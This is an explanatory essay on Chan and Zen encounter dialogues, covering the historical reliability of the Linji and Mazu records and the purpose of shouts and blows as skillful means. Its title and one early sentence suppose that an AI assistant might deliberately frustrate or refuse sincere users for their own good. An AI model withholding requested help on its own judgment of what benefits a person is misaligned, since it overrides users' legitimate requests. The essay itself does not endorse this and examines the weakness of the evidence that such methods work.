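# Confrontational Chan and Zen Teaching as Skillful Means, and Whether AI Assistants Could Learn to Frustrate Users for Their Benefit

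## What are encounter dialogues, and did they happen as written?

Chan is a school of Chinese Buddhism that grew out of a loose movement of meditation specialists in the sixth century. By the end of the tenth century, it had become perhaps the strongest force in Chinese Buddhism. In Japan, and later in the West, the tradition is called Zen. Much of its literature consists of short exchanges between a teacher and a student. In one exchange from the *Record of Linji*, the collected sayings of the teacher Linji Yixuan (died 866), a monk asks Linji for the main meaning of the Buddha's teaching. Linji shouts, and the monk bows.

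Chan commentators read Linji's shout as compassionate because they think he gave this monk the reply that could help him. No one in the passage explains the shout, and a new reader will probably take it for rudeness or a joke. Scholars call such exchanges encounter dialogues, and in some of them the teacher uses a stick instead of shouting. If the stories are reliable evidence, they are a precedent for frustrating sincere questioners for their own good, whether the one answering is a monk, a schoolteacher or an AI assistant. Their reliability depends on what kind of writing they are and when people wrote them down.

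### What a reader needs to know first

Chan Buddhists place each teacher in a lineage of masters and students that runs back to the Buddha through Bodhidharma, an Indian monk about whom historians can establish almost nothing. The part of the lineage most relevant to shouting and hitting starts with Mazu Daoyi (709–788), who taught in what is now Jiangxi province and whose following historians call the Hongzhou school. Mazu taught Baizhang Huaihai (749–814), who taught Huangbo Xiyun (died about 850), who taught Linji. Linji became known for shouting, and Deshan Xuanjian, a contemporary from another branch, became known for hitting students with a stick.

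These teachers believed, like many Buddhists in the Mahayana, that every person has buddha-nature. The Mahayana is the broad movement that includes Chan and most of East Asian Buddhism. Buddha-nature is the capacity for awakening or, on a stronger reading, awakening itself, already present in an ordinary confused mind. Mazu held the stronger view. In *Seeing through Zen*, the historian of Chan McRae (2003) presents Mazu's doctrine in a passage that treats snapping the fingers, moving the eyes, and even greed and anger as buddha-nature at work. On that view, a student who asks how to reach awakening is already mistaken, because he treats as distant something he is using to ask. A clear and helpful lecture on the stages of the path would only reinforce his mistake.

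The other idea is skillful means (Sanskrit *upāya*), a teaching method that someone chooses to suit a particular listener's condition and that need not state the final truth. The classic illustration is a parable in the *Lotus Sutra*, a Mahayana scripture. A father sees his house on fire with his children inside, too absorbed in their games to listen. He calls out that the carts they have always wanted are waiting at the gate. They run out, and he gives each child a better cart than he promised. The speakers in the sutra agree that the father told no lie.

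The parable concerns a false promise, which is pleasant to hear, but extending it to cover a blow takes only a small step. If a teaching is good because it fits the listener and affects him in the right way, it need not be pleasant or polite. The epitaph of Huizhen (673–751), a monk with closer ties to two other Buddhist schools than to Chan, contains an early statement of this logic. Someone asked him how a person without faith could find any motivation. He answered that great compassion can make a student whimper, just as a mother yells at her choking baby to frighten the obstruction loose. The mother means no harm and has no time to explain.

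Older Buddhist practice already gave the teacher a role something like a physician's. McRae's *Encounter Dialogue and the Transformation of the Spiritual Path in Chinese Ch'an* ("Ch'an" is an older spelling of "Chan") describes a model in which students progress through many stages over many lifetimes, while a more advanced teacher identifies each student's particular problem and assigns the meditation that treats it. Zhiyi (538–597) organised the meditation techniques known in China into such a system. In his later work he also let practitioners switch techniques from moment to moment, as their condition required. Chan teachers, as the stories present them, abandoned the stages but still adapted the treatment to each student, and they gave it immediately, in conversation.

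A doctrine that judges methods by their fit and results can justify nearly any method, as long as someone vouches for the results. Chan relies on the stories for evidence of those results.

### What counts as an encounter dialogue

McRae's *The Antecedents of Encounter Dialogue in Chinese Ch'an Buddhism* centres its definition of encounter dialogue on teachers who use words and physical acts to trigger a student's awakening, because they cannot simply order him to awaken. McRae excludes questions that ask for an account of Buddhist doctrine and answers that supply one, since such talk is only about seeking and does nothing for the seeker present. He concedes that the definition is an idealisation, and that people can recognise an encounter dialogue more easily than they can list its characteristics.

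In his 2003 book, McRae still tries to list the features of encounter dialogues. The first is openly circular: they are what one finds in the books that scholars already recognise as containing them, mainly histories of the lineage and the collected sayings of single masters. The second is that the writers present every exchange as a real event between real people, even when the student is an anonymous monk. McRae insists that this realism is a literary effect, which the writers achieved largely by using everyday speech. The last feature is the content. Instead of exchanging ideas straightforwardly, the speakers use replies that do not follow, gestures, shouts, and blows with hand, foot or stick. McRae sees a mismatch of intentions behind all this, since the student wants help advancing along a spiritual path and the master will not admit that there is one.

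He compares the two attitudes to board games. The student acts as if he were playing snakes and ladders, moving his own piece towards the last square. The master answers as if they were playing go, which needs an opponent and has no track to move along.

Some replies that now look deliberately baffling may seem that way only because later readers lost the idiom. One famous answer to the question of what "Buddha" means is "three pounds of hemp", which generations of readers have admired as pure illogic. According to McRae, that amount of hemp was the standard allotment of cloth for a set of monk's robes under the Tang dynasty (618–907), so the answer meant, more or less, that a set of robes is all it takes.

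### The gap of 164 years

Mazu died in 788, but the first surviving book in which he and his students behave this way is the *Anthology of the Patriarchal Hall*, which two monks compiled in 952 at Quanzhou, on the southeast coast. The Tang had collapsed and much of the country was in disorder, but the southeast was comparatively peaceful. McRae says he imagines monks arriving there from all over and telling the same sort of story about their teachers, until the compilers realised how widespread the stories were and how easily another war could wipe them out. No earlier surviving text resembles the anthology, which contains twenty fascicles of already polished anecdotes, with variant versions and comments.

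The lack of early encounter dialogue texts matters because a fair amount of other writing from the period survives. Mazu's own school produced a history of the lineage in 801, the *Transmissions of Treasure Grove*. Its surviving parts are full of invented dialogue between enlightened masters, but none of it is in the encounter style. Scholars used to assume that the lost parts, which dealt with Mazu and his circle, held the familiar stories. McRae rejects this assumption because nothing in the surviving parts supports it. He also points to the manuscripts from the cave at Dunhuang, in the far northwest, which transformed the study of early Chan. They include verses by the immediate teacher of the two compilers, but no encounter dialogue has been found among them. McRae qualifies this slightly in a footnote, saying he had begun to look at some Dunhuang dialogues that might test the boundary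 of his definition.

The story of Mazu and the tile shows how an anecdote could gain detail in later written versions. Mazu is sitting in meditation when Huairang, whom the tradition counts as his teacher, sits down opposite him and starts rubbing a tile. Huairang says he is making it into a mirror. Mazu objects that nobody can make a mirror out of a tile, and Huairang asks how, in that case, anyone can become a buddha by sitting in meditation. The core of the story is about that bare in the *Anthology*. In the *Transmission of the Lamp*, the most influential of the lineage histories, which appeared in 1004, the scene has a date and a named chapel. Huairang also gives a further speech about whether to hit the cart or the ox, and Mazu feels at the end as though he has drunk ghee. McRae found nothing like the story in Huairang's epitaph of 815, which two of Mazu's own disciples had requested.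 His rule of thumb is that precise detail in Chan texts is usually a sign of a later date.

Even the wording differs from how the speakers talked. The transcribers put every conversation into the standard colloquial language of the capital, including conversations between southerners who would never have talked that way. Editors then revised the stories, making them more colloquial over time. People who lived centuries later thus helped create the feeling of being in the room that persuades so many readers.

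McRae therefore advises reading the *Anthology* as evidence of how Chan Buddhists thought and wrote in the tenth century rather than of what happened in the eighth. He still considers the legends more important than whatever a few monks in Jiangxi once said to each other, because thousands of people shaped the legends and trained by them over many generations.

### Mazu and Linji under the editors

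The separate books of sayings that carry the masters' names raise the same problem. Poceski examines Mazu's in *Mazu yulu and the Creation of the Chan Records of Sayings* (*yulu* means "record of sayings"). It probably first appeared as a whole in a collection whose preface dates from 1085, almost three hundred years after Mazu's death. The editors ran together a short biography, three sermons and thirty-two brief dialogues without a break. In the sermons, Mazu is a rather traditional preacher who strings together quotations from scripture, mostly without naming the source, and explains them. The sermons alone give little reason to think of him as a rebel.

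The records of Mazu's successors are stronger evidence. Pei Xiu, a government official who studied with Huangbo, took notes on his teaching that date from the 840s, and disciples compiled a long record of Baizhang soon after Baizhang's death. Poceski finds no encounter dialogue of the classical type in either. A second, shorter Baizhang record, from the Song dynasty that began in 960, does have the later format. In this small sample, the records closest to a teacher's lifetime look most like ordinary Buddhist instruction. Buckelew (2019), reviewing Poceski's later book *The Records of Mazu and the Making of Classical Chan Literature*, describes a similar progression in the sources translated there, from an inscription made shortly after Mazu's death to texts from several centuries later, when his image as an iconoclast was more or less complete.

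Poceski objects to the view that Song writers made it all up as firmly as he objects to naive trust, because virtually everything in the Mazu record already exists in some earlier text. The Song editors gathered whatever they could find and seem to have made no serious attempt to verify it, which makes them poor historians rather than forgers.

The editors' motives are easier to see in Linji's case. Linji wrote nothing. Welter's *The Textual History of the Linji lu (Record of Linji)* traces his sayings from the first fragments in the *Anthology* of 952, through the *Transmission of the Lamp* of 1004 and a first full version in 1036, to the standard text of 1120, some 250 years after his death. By the early Song, monks who claimed descent from Linji had powerful friends at court. Yang Yi, a leading official and man of letters, edited the 1004 history and wrote its preface. Li Zunxu, a son-in-law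 of the emperor, compiled the 1036 work. Both men were disciples of masters in the Linji line, and Li said his purpose was to document the achievements of one such master and his students.

Welter's best example of how this changed the stories is a sermon about the "true man with no rank", Linji's phrase for what is awake in each of his listeners. A monk asks who this true man is. In the 952 version, Linji hits him and calls the true man an impure thing. In the more developed of the two surviving versions of the 1004 history, Linji climbs down from his seat, grabs the monk, orders him to speak, lets go of him when he tries, and calls the true man a dried shit stick. That version became standard. The blow was there from the start, but later editors added the staging and the swearing. Welter reads these changes as part of a deliberate effort to make Linji a new and more dynamic kind of patriarch.

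The same people also had a stake in the lineage. In the *Anthology*, a teacher named Dayu has the main part in Linji's awakening, and Huangbo has a lesser one. Later versions expand Huangbo's role, until Huangbo himself plans Linji's visit to Dayu. The 1036 compilation was the first to present the sayings of Mazu, Baizhang, Huangbo and Linji as those of four successive generations. The line of descent given above is therefore partly an argument that a successful faction made about itself.

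### Signs of an earlier practice

None of this shows that Chan teachers before 952 talked like everybody else. A book's contents can be older than the book, and the *Anthology* had written sources. Its compilers mention that many more of Linji's dialogues could be found in a "separate record", which is now lost. Welter cites the Japanese historian Yanagida Seizan's suggestion that students of popular masters rarely spoke with them privately and took secret notes when they did. In the *Record of Linji*, Linji mocks students who copy some decrepit old man's words into a big notebook and wrap it up so that no one else can see it.

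McRae did more than most to undermine the stories as reports, but he also collected the best evidence that they had some basis in fact. A lineage history from the 710s attributes what its compiler calls "questions about things" to several early masters. Shenxiu (606?–706), the first Chan teacher to become a celebrity at the imperial court, sees a bird fly past and asks, "What is that?" He also asks whether his listeners can meditate on the tip of a hanging branch. His teacher Hongren describes a little house full of dirt and weeds and asks what it is, then asks what it is once somebody has swept it clean. McRae does not trust all the attributions, and one of the supposed masters has no known connection with Chan. But the compiler was a successor of Shenxiu, so teachers in his circle probably did ask such things. He recorded only what the masters said, so we don't know how the students answered,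 or whether they did.

Eighth-century epitaphs provide a little more evidence. Two literary men gathered the remembered sayings of Shenxiu's student Yifu but included none of them in the epitaphs they wrote, from which McRae infers that the sayings were of some special kind. When an official asked the monk Fayun (died 766) whether the Buddha's teaching had been transmitted to him, Fayun replied that he had a sandalwood statue to which he paid his respects. Huizhen, who spoke of the choking baby, said that he used "the Chan style of teaching" when people did not understand him, so such a style apparently existed by his time. McRae allows that a sceptic could call these replies ordinary metaphors, but he thinks encounter dialogue, or something close to it, went on in what he calls the back rooms of monasteries for generations before it became respectable to write down what a mere student had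 said. In his earlier essay, he supposed that the written dialogues began as an imitation of real practice and that monks later modelled their speech on the texts.

Part of the practice may never have been spontaneous. A manual from Shenxiu's school scripts both sides of an initiation. The teacher strikes a wooden board and asks whether the students hear the sound. They answer that they do, he asks what this hearing is like, and they give another set reply. McRae suggests that encounter dialogue grew at least partly out of ceremonies like this one. If he is right, some of the material comes from exchanges that teacher and students had both learned beforehand, rather than from a master reacting freshly to each person.

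There is also fairly good evidence that early teachers used odd questions and oblique answers, but the evidence that they used shouts and blows, the kind of confrontation this report is about, comes mostly from the later books. No teacher hits a student in McRae's eighth-century examples, and the only person who yells is the mother in Huizhen's comparison. The nearest thing to harshness is a remark that Faru (638–689), another student of Hongren, could scold people severely without making them resentful because his anger was like two empty boats bumping together on a lake.

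### What the stories can be evidence of

Even in the later tradition, only some masters used shouts and blows, as the Chinese scholar-monk Yinshun observed. Linji and Deshan are famous for them partly because most teachers taught in other ways. Treating the two as typical means generalising from the cases people found most worth retelling.

Stories survived only if people retold them. McRae describes how monks passed the anecdotes around, compared them, asked one teacher what he made of another's reply, and sometimes moved a good line from one master to another. A master's reputation depended on how much interest his stories attracted. Editors then changed the surviving stories to make them more useful for religious training, and from the eleventh century on, compilers drew on the same material for the koan collections, books of old exchanges for students to work on. No one at any stage had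 a reason to preserve a story in which a teacher shouted at a monk and nothing came of it.

The dialogues do include failures. Masters send some students away as not serious, and occasionally a student catches the master in a mistake. But a failure often leads to success, as with Linji, who took three beatings from Huangbo and was about to leave before he awoke. There are no stories about monks who were beaten, learned nothing and left for good. Mazu's record credits him with 139 distinguished disciples and preserves thirty-two dialogues, but nobody wrote down how many other people came to him over the decades or how his treatment affected them.

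The stories do show an ideal that Chan Buddhists held in the tenth and eleventh centuries. They believed that a teacher who saw a student's condition clearly might help him most by refusing him what he asked for, and that such a refusal could be kind even when it hurt. They put a great deal of editorial work into stories that expressed this ideal. The stories can't show how often the method worked, because the editors kept mainly the successes. They also can't show whether a blow caused an awakening. In the standard version, Linji had already trained on Huangbo's mountain for three years when he first put his question, and the story would read the same if he had been about to awaken anyway.

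## What were a shout or a blow meant to do to the student?

The story of Linji's awakening is the best source for an answer because it follows one student from the blows to their result. Its account of what happened on Huangbo's mountain may not be accurate, but it shows what its editors thought a blow could do and how much that depended on help from other people.

### Three blows and a second teacher

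Sasaki's translation of *The Record of Linji* gives the story in its standard form. Linji has lived in Huangbo's monastery for three years and has never asked him for instruction. When the head monk asks why, Linji says he doesn't know what to ask. The head monk tells him to ask what the cardinal principle of the Buddha's teaching is. Linji goes to Huangbo, who hits him before he has finished speaking. Linji tells the head monk he doesn't understand, and the head monk sends him back. Linji asks three times in all, and Huangbo hits him each time.

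Linji decides to leave because he believes an obstruction from his past karma, the effect of his earlier deeds, keeps him from grasping what Huangbo means. The head monk tells Linji to say goodbye properly, then goes to Huangbo first and asks him to handle this promising young man "expediently", a term from the vocabulary of skillful means. Huangbo sends Linji to a teacher named Dayu, saying Dayu is sure to explain things.

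Dayu asks what Huangbo had to say. Linji describes the three questions and the three blows, and says he doesn't know whether he was at fault. Dayu exclaims that Huangbo has been such a grandmother that he wore himself out over Linji's troubles, yet Linji is asking about fault. At these words Linji awakens and cries that there isn't so much to Huangbo's teaching after all. Dayu grabs him, calls him a bed-wetting little devil and demands to know what he has seen. Linji jabs Dayu three times in the side. Dayu shoves him away and says that Linji's teacher is Huangbo, so this is none of Dayu's business.

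Back on the mountain, Linji tells Huangbo that he owes it all to Huangbo's "grandmotherly kindness". When Huangbo hears what happened, he says he would like to give Dayu a good dose of the stick. Linji tells him to take it right now and slaps him. Huangbo calls him a lunatic and tells an attendant to take him to the Monks' Hall.

Chan writers use "grandmotherly kindness" as a mildly reproachful phrase for a teacher's excessive care, often when the treatment looks cruel. *Rinzai's Great Enlightenment*, by the twentieth-century Japanese Zen teacher Yamada Kōun, uses Linji's Japanese name and renders the line as saying that Huangbo was "overly gentle". Calling three blows overly gentle makes sense if the student already has what he is asking for, because even a blow is then more help than he strictly needs. Linji later told his own listeners that they were no different from the Buddha and asked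 them what they lacked.

Huangbo's blows alone did Linji no good. After the third, Linji understood no more than before, had concluded that he was unfit for the training, and was leaving. Hisamatsu Shin'ichi, a Japanese philosopher who lectured on the story at a Zen retreat in 1962, thought very highly of the blows. According to his *On the Record of Rinzai*, Huangbo's blow rejected everything an unawakened person says or does, rather than a particular mistake. But he acknowledges that the blow did not awaken Linji, and says that Linji awakened at Dayu's words.

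Dayu told Linji that Huangbo had meant the blows as help, without explaining any cardinal principle. Linji had taken them as punishment and arrived still looking for his offence. If they were help, there was no offence to find. Hisamatsu would consider this reading too shallow. He thinks Linji's question about fault expressed all his doubt about whether he had acted against awakening itself, and he says that Linji not only learned why Huangbo had struck him but "became the very blows". Nobody could confirm that from a text. But on Hisamatsu's account too, the blows left Linji with a question that he needed another person to help him get beyond.

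The head monk deserves some credit as well. He noticed that Linji had never asked for instruction, supplied the question, sent him back after he failed, and spoke to Huangbo on his behalf. Without him, Linji might never have asked, or might have left after the third blow and gone somewhere that helped him less. Chan masters also argued about the credit, but they considered only the two teachers, Huangbo and Dayu. In the record, the master Guishan asks his student Yangshan which of them helped Linji. Yangshan refuses to choose, answering that Linji rode on the tiger's head and also seized its tail.

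A shorter story about a senior monk named Ding is similar. In J. C. Cleary's translation in *Three Chan Classics* (Numata Center, 1999), Ding asks Linji about the great meaning of the Buddha's teaching. Linji gets down from his bench, takes hold of him, slaps him and pushes him away. Ding stands there for a long time. A monk looking on asks why he doesn't bow, and as Ding bows he awakens. Here too the awakening comes after somebody else has spoken, but the onlooker explains nothing and only reminds Ding to bow. A sceptic could say that Ding needed time, and that any interruption would have had the same effect.

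### What the blow was supposed to change

Yamada refuses to say why Huangbo struck Linji, because teachers test students on that question in private interviews about the story. The people best able to explain the blow therefore have a professional reason not to. Readers must infer its purpose from Linji's sermons and from the exchanges in which he hits people. These support several explanations, but none fits every case.

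Linji says in his sermons that students fail because they do not believe in themselves. They can't believe that the person listening to him at this moment is already a buddha, so they look elsewhere and gain only fine words. He compares them to Yajnadatta, a man in a Buddhist tale who thought he had lost his head because he could not see it in a mirror, and who calmed down only when he stopped searching. On this view, as on Mazu's, a lecture would only encourage the search, while a blow ends the conversation without giving the student anything to write down.

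Linji also preached at length, and in his sermons he explained the point that a blow was supposed to make without words. He apologised for these explanations, calling them creeping vines that might entangle his listeners, but he kept giving them. Many of the monks he hit had probably heard the theory already, and Linji himself had studied the scriptures and monastic rules before he met Huangbo. The blow may have been meant for someone who knew the doctrine well but still didn't apply it to himself.

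In at least six exchanges in the record, Linji hits a monk who has stopped to think of what to say. One monk asks about walking on the edge of a sword. Linji says, "A disaster," and hits him while he is working out a reply. Another monk shouts as soon as Linji asks where he comes from, presumably to show that he needs no time. Linji salutes him and sits down. The monk isn't prepared for politeness, so he hesitates, and Linji hits him. Linquan, an abbot who wrote a preface to the record in 1297, admired Linji for giving nobody time to think. The reasoning seems to be that a monk who pauses is composing an answer to satisfy the teacher, and has turned away from the mind he already has.

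Linji also hits students who do not hesitate, so hesitation cannot be the only offence. He holds up his whisk, the brush a Chan master carried when he taught, and a monk bows at once. Linji hits him. Another monk comes in and ignores the whisk, and Linji hits him too. A nun answers Linji with a shout, he tells her to say more, she shouts again, and he hits her.

Perhaps Linji hit some of the quick students because he thought they had copied their responses from others. A blow, or the threat of one, would then test whether an insight was the student's own. Dayu tests Linji this way when he grabs him. Anyone could boast that there isn't much to Huangbo's teaching, so Dayu demands an immediate response that Linji could not have prepared.

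The test is less convincing in the case of Longya. He asks Linji a stock Chan question, what Bodhidharma meant by coming from the West. Linji asks him for a back brace, takes it and hits him with it. Longya tells him to go ahead and hit, but says there is still no such meaning. He then asks another teacher, Cuiwei, who does the same with a cushion, and Longya gives the same answer word for word. Years later, when Longya has his own temple, a student asks whether he approved of those two teachers. He says he approved of them deeply, but there is still no meaning. He may be sure of his view, or he may be reciting a line he had learned. Linji and Cuiwei may have been able to tell from his face and voice, but readers have only his words, which are the same in both cases.

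### Deshan's thirty blows and Dongshan's sixty

Watson (1993), in *The Zen Teachings of Master Lin-chi*, credits Deshan with introducing the practice of carrying a stick to hit students. Deshan announced that a monk would get thirty blows whether or not he could speak. When Linji heard about this, he sent his attendant Lepu to ask why a monk who could speak should be hit. Linji told Lepu to wait until Deshan was about to hit him, then grab the stick, pull it and see what Deshan did.

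Lepu follows his instructions. Deshan hits him, Lepu catches hold of the stick and pulls, and Deshan goes back to his room. When Lepu reports this, Linji says he had always had his doubts about the old fellow, but asks whether Lepu saw Deshan all the same. Lepu tries to think of an answer, and Linji hits him. This is the clearest case in the record of a blow that exposes a borrowed response. Lepu had carried out Linji's instructions perfectly but had no answer of his own when Linji asked for one.

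Deshan's announcement makes better sense as a denial of the premise behind the question than as a rule of conduct, because a monk can do nothing to comply with it. The premise is that a monk can get what he is after by speaking, or by keeping silent to avoid the stick. Watson explains the underlying doctrine that the highest truth is empty, by which Mahayana writers mean that it has no describable characteristics. It is a single whole, and any term divides it. Even the word "emptiness" fails, since it suggests that something else is not empty. A teacher who believes this can't correct a bad answer by supplying a good one. Hisamatsu also reads Deshan this way. On his reading, someone who has not awakened gets the thirty blows whether he speaks or not, and the problem does not arise for someone who has.

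Linji once arrived at an army camp for a meal, pointed to a pillar by the gate, and asked the officers whether it was ordinary or holy. When they said nothing, he struck the pillar and told them that even if they could say something, it would still be just a wooden post.

If a teacher hits a student whatever he answers, the student can't learn from the blows which answers were better. At most he can infer that he should not be answering at all, and he might as easily infer that the teacher is arbitrary or, as Linji did, that something is wrong with himself. He can't tell from the blow which of these is right, so a great deal depends on what happens to him next.

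The case of Dongshan Shouchu, the monk who later gave the answer about three pounds of hemp, shows how little the blow itself may matter. It appears in *Wumen's Gate*, a collection of forty-eight koans that the monk Wumen Huikai published with his comments in 1228. English readers often know it as "Dongshan's sixty blows", although the Numata Center translation has thirty. When Dongshan comes to study with the master Yunmen, Yunmen asks where he has come from, where he spent the summer and when he left. Dongshan names a place, a temple and a date, and Yunmen says he forgives him the blows. The next day Dongshan asks where he was at fault. He awakens when Yunmen calls him a "rice-bag" and exclaims that he has been through Jiangxi and Hunan and still goes on like this.

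Dongshan's story contains no actual blow. He gave Yunmen three truthful answers, and Yunmen told him he deserved a beating for them. Wumen pictures him spending the night in a sea of affirmation and denial. Like Linji, Dongshan could not tell what he had done wrong, so he asked a teacher. In his verse on the case, Wumen writes that the first arrow was superficial and the second struck deep. But Dayu's remark reassured Linji about how he had been treated, whereas Yunmen's second remark was ruder than his first. So the two stories do not agree that a student must be told someone has been kind to him. In both, though, the student stays troubled enough to ask again, and a teacher is there when he does.

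Wumen also sets a trap for his readers by asking whether Dongshan deserved the blows. As with Deshan's announcement, either choice gets them into trouble. If Dongshan did deserve the blows, then all the grasses and trees deserve them too, and if he did not, Yunmen is a liar.

### The four shouts

By tradition, Mazu was the first master to shout at his students. According to Watson, the shout sounded something like *khat* in the Chinese of the period, and it survives in Japanese as *katsu*. In a story in Sasaki's notes, Baizhang tells Huangbo that one of Mazu's shouts left him deaf for three days, and Huangbo gasps.

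Linji came closer than his predecessors to offering a theory of the shout. He told a monk that a shout is sometimes like the precious sword of the diamond king, sometimes like a golden-haired lion crouching on the ground, and sometimes like the probing pole and the shade that fishermen use to look below the surface of the water. Sometimes, he added, a shout does not function as a shout. He asked the monk how he understood this, and when the monk tried to think of an answer, Linji shouted.

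The sword is the easiest to interpret. A diamond blade cuts through anything, so this shout would cut off whatever the student is thinking or saying. The crouching lion has not yet sprung. Guo Tianxi, an official who wrote a preface to the record in 1298, describes Linji as a lion whose roar bursts the hearts and brains of jackals and foxes. This shout probably works by intimidation, and it would leave a student with no pretense to hide behind, or simply terrified.

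The pole and shade are tools for finding something out, and a teacher who shouts in this way wants to see what the student does. In one exchange, an experienced elder asks Linji whether he should bow, which is already a bit of a challenge. Linji shouts and the elder bows. "A fine petty thief!" says Linji. The elder cries "Thief!" back at him and walks out. Linji then asks the head monk whether there was any fault in this, and whose it was. He treats the elder's response as something to examine.

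Linji does not explain the shout that does not function as a shout. It may have no purpose, expressing the teacher's own state without being meant to change anyone else's. He may also have added it to stop his students from learning the sword, the lion and the pole as a code. In his sermons he warns students that verbal teachings are temporary medicines, and he complains that the students turn the free expressions of the ancients into categories.

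The comparisons don't let a reader identify a particular shout. Linji's shout at the end of that conversation could belong to any of the four kinds. On another occasion, two head monks met and shouted at the same moment. A monk asked Linji whether there were host and guest in this, or roughly, whether one man was in command of the encounter and the other was not. Linji said that host and guest were obvious, and told the assembly that if they wanted to understand, they should ask the two head monks. If two simultaneous shouts can differ so much, then a shout's meaning depends on the people involved and the moment, and a written record preserves very little of either.

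### Rank, routine and the borrowed staff

All these explanations assume that the teacher shouts or strikes for the student's sake. He may also do it to demonstrate his own authority. *Inventing Chinese Buddhas* (Buckelew 2018) studies how Chan Buddhists came to claim an authority equal to the Buddha's, which helped them dominate elite monastic Buddhism under the Song. According to the scriptures, people could recognise the Buddha by special marks on his body. A Chan master had no such marks, so he needed other ways to show that he was a buddha and to judge which students deserved a place in the lineage. Buckelew approaches Chan literature as performance and describes encounter dialogue as a battlefield for rivals to buddhahood. A blow is well suited to such a contest because it shows everyone present who is judging whom.

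Linji's record contains plenty of rivalry. He tells one abbot that the abbot has lost, and Guishan and Yangshan discuss his encounters as if they were scoring a match. The worst case concerns Mount Jing, where five hundred monks lived but few asked the master for instruction. Huangbo sends Linji there. Linji walks into the hall in his travelling clothes, shouts when the master raises his head, and leaves as the master starts to open his mouth. Most of the monks then drift away. Nobody awakens in this story, and no student has asked for anything.

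Other passages suggest that blows were routine. When a monk named Dajue arrives, Linji holds up his whisk, Dajue spreads his mat, Linji throws the whisk down, and Dajue rolls up the mat and goes into the hall. The other monks wonder whether he is an old friend of the master's, since he did not bow and yet Linji did not beat him. Evidently they expected a newcomer who failed to bow to be beaten. Another master, Jinniu, complains that host and guest should observe the prescribed formalities in an interview and asks why Linji is so rude. Linji answers by hitting him. McRae's suggestion that encounter dialogue grew partly out of scripted initiations would explain some of this. But if monks knew when to expect a blow, it can't have done much to shock them out of their habits of thought.

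Blows may also have become a routine for the people who wrote the stories down. In the standard text, Linji meets an old woman on the road, she walks off in the middle of their conversation, he calls to her, she turns her head, and he hits her. According to Sasaki's notes, several other versions have him walk away instead, and this makes more sense because she was presumably some distance off by then and it is hard to imagine Linji running after her. It isn't possible to determine which version is the oldest, but at least one editor seems to have thought the story could end acceptably with or without a blow, and whoever wrote the blow did not need a student to benefit from it.

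One passage is a good test of these readings because Linji offers to be the one who is beaten. He tells the assembly that he asked Huangbo three times about the true meaning of the Buddha's teaching and was beaten three times, and he compares the blows to the touch of a bitter herb. He says he still thinks he deserves a beating and asks who can give him one. A monk steps forward and says he can. Linji picks up the staff and holds it out to him, but the monk hesitates to take it, and Linji hits him.

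This makes good sense if the blow is a kindness. Linji values what Huangbo did to him enough to ask for more of it. The monk claims an ability, and when Linji offers him the staff, he learns within a second that he lacks it, which is a more exact lesson than a lecture on self-confidence. But it is awkward for this reading that the monk hadn't asked for a lesson and had only volunteered to do what his teacher requested.

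The scene can be read as a display of authority before an audience. On this reading, Linji risks little by inviting a beating, since few monks would dare to hit their abbot. Recalling his own beatings reminds everyone whose heir he is, and at the end he is the one using the staff, as usual. But other stories suggest that the risk was real. In one of them, Linji knocks Huangbo down with Huangbo's own stick. A monk helps Huangbo up and asks why he tolerates such rudeness, and Huangbo hits that monk instead of Linji. A teacher who only wanted deference would be unlikely to do that. One could reply that in Chan a student proves himself fit to succeed his master by standing up to him, and Guishan does say that only a student whose insight surpasses his teacher's is worthy to be his heir. But anyone who defends the authority reading this way must accept that students can challenge their master's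 authority.

The idea of a ritual explains the volunteer monk's behavior better than Linji's. The monk comes forward and gives the expected response to a master's challenge, but when Linji hands him a real stick, he doesn't know what to do with it. If there was a script, Linji seems to have departed from it on purpose.

The same blow could teach the monk something and impress everyone else, so the passage could show both kindness and display. We could tell them apart by what the teacher did afterwards. When the blows had failed, Huangbo sent Linji to Dayu, and when Linji came back, Huangbo asked him what Dayu had said. The record includes no second conversation with the monk who hesitated over the staff, and the compilers go straight on to a question about the edge of a sword.

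## How did a teacher judge which treatment a student needed?

Harsh methods are defended on the grounds that a blow is kind when it suits the student. This defence fails if the teacher misjudges the student, so it depends on the teacher's ability to read capacity, the Chan term for a student's readiness to awaken. Linji was sure he had this ability. He said that even if the celebrated bodhisattvas (beings close to buddhahood) Manjusri and Samantabhadra came to ask him about the teaching, he would have sized them up as soon as they opened their mouths. In the Numata Center translation, he explains that he can do this because his perception is different.

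Nobody else could use that explanation. In other sermons, though, Linji says more about what he looked for and what he did about it.

### Three kinds of student, and a fourth

Linji says that he sorts the students who come to him into three kinds by capacity. If a student's capacity is below average, Linji snatches away his "state" but leaves him his "dharma". If it is better than average, Linji snatches away both. If it is superior, he takes away neither, nor does he take away the student himself. Linji would not put a man of extraordinary understanding in any category, and would act with his "whole body" when meeting him.

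"State" translates the Chinese word *jing*, which covers anything the mind is aware of, from a landscape to a mood reached in meditation. "Dharma" can mean the Buddha's teaching, but also a thing or a method, and the Numata Center version translates the two terms as "objects" and "methods". Linji probably means that a weaker student must give up the experience he is attached to but may keep the teaching he practises by, since he would be lost without it. A better student can do without both. The teacher takes nothing from a superior student, who isn't clinging to anything.

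Linji doesn't mention shouts or blows here. He could take away a student's state by asking a question, or just by not being impressed. The better-than-average students lose the most, so he doesn't reserve the roughest treatment for the dullest. He doesn't say how he tells one kind of student from another.

In *The Three Types of Zen Students*, a talk for present-day practitioners, Goodson (2025) explains capacity as "root ability" and denies that differences in it make one student's life worth less than another's. Of two people who learn the piano, one may become a concert pianist and the other a school music teacher, and Goodson thinks both have fulfilled their potential. This fits Linji's insistence that his listeners lack nothing. But a teacher who sorts students on arrival has to judge their potential at the first meeting.

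Linji comes closest to a usable rule in a sermon about students who depend on things. He says that if they come using their hands, he hits them on the hands, if they use their mouths, he hits them in the mouth, and if they use their eyes, he hits them in the eye. Another teacher could roughly follow this rule by finding out what a student depends on and taking it away. However, Linji adds that almost everyone who comes to him depends on something. Under this rule, he would hit nearly every student and vary only the place, which is hard to reconcile with a scheme in which some students keep their dharma and others keep everything.

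### Taking away the person or the scene

At an evening gathering, Linji described four procedures. Sometimes he took away the person but not the scene, sometimes the scene but not the person, sometimes both, and sometimes neither. "Scene" again translates *jing*. The "person" is whoever is having the experience, along with his ideas about himself.

Suppose a monk is proud of how calm his meditation has become. His teacher could challenge the pride without questioning the calm, perhaps by asking who achieved it. He could leave the monk's self-confidence alone and treat the calm as nothing special. He could challenge both, so that the monk has neither an achievement nor an achiever to rely on. Or he could challenge neither, agree that the morning is calm, and go to breakfast with him.

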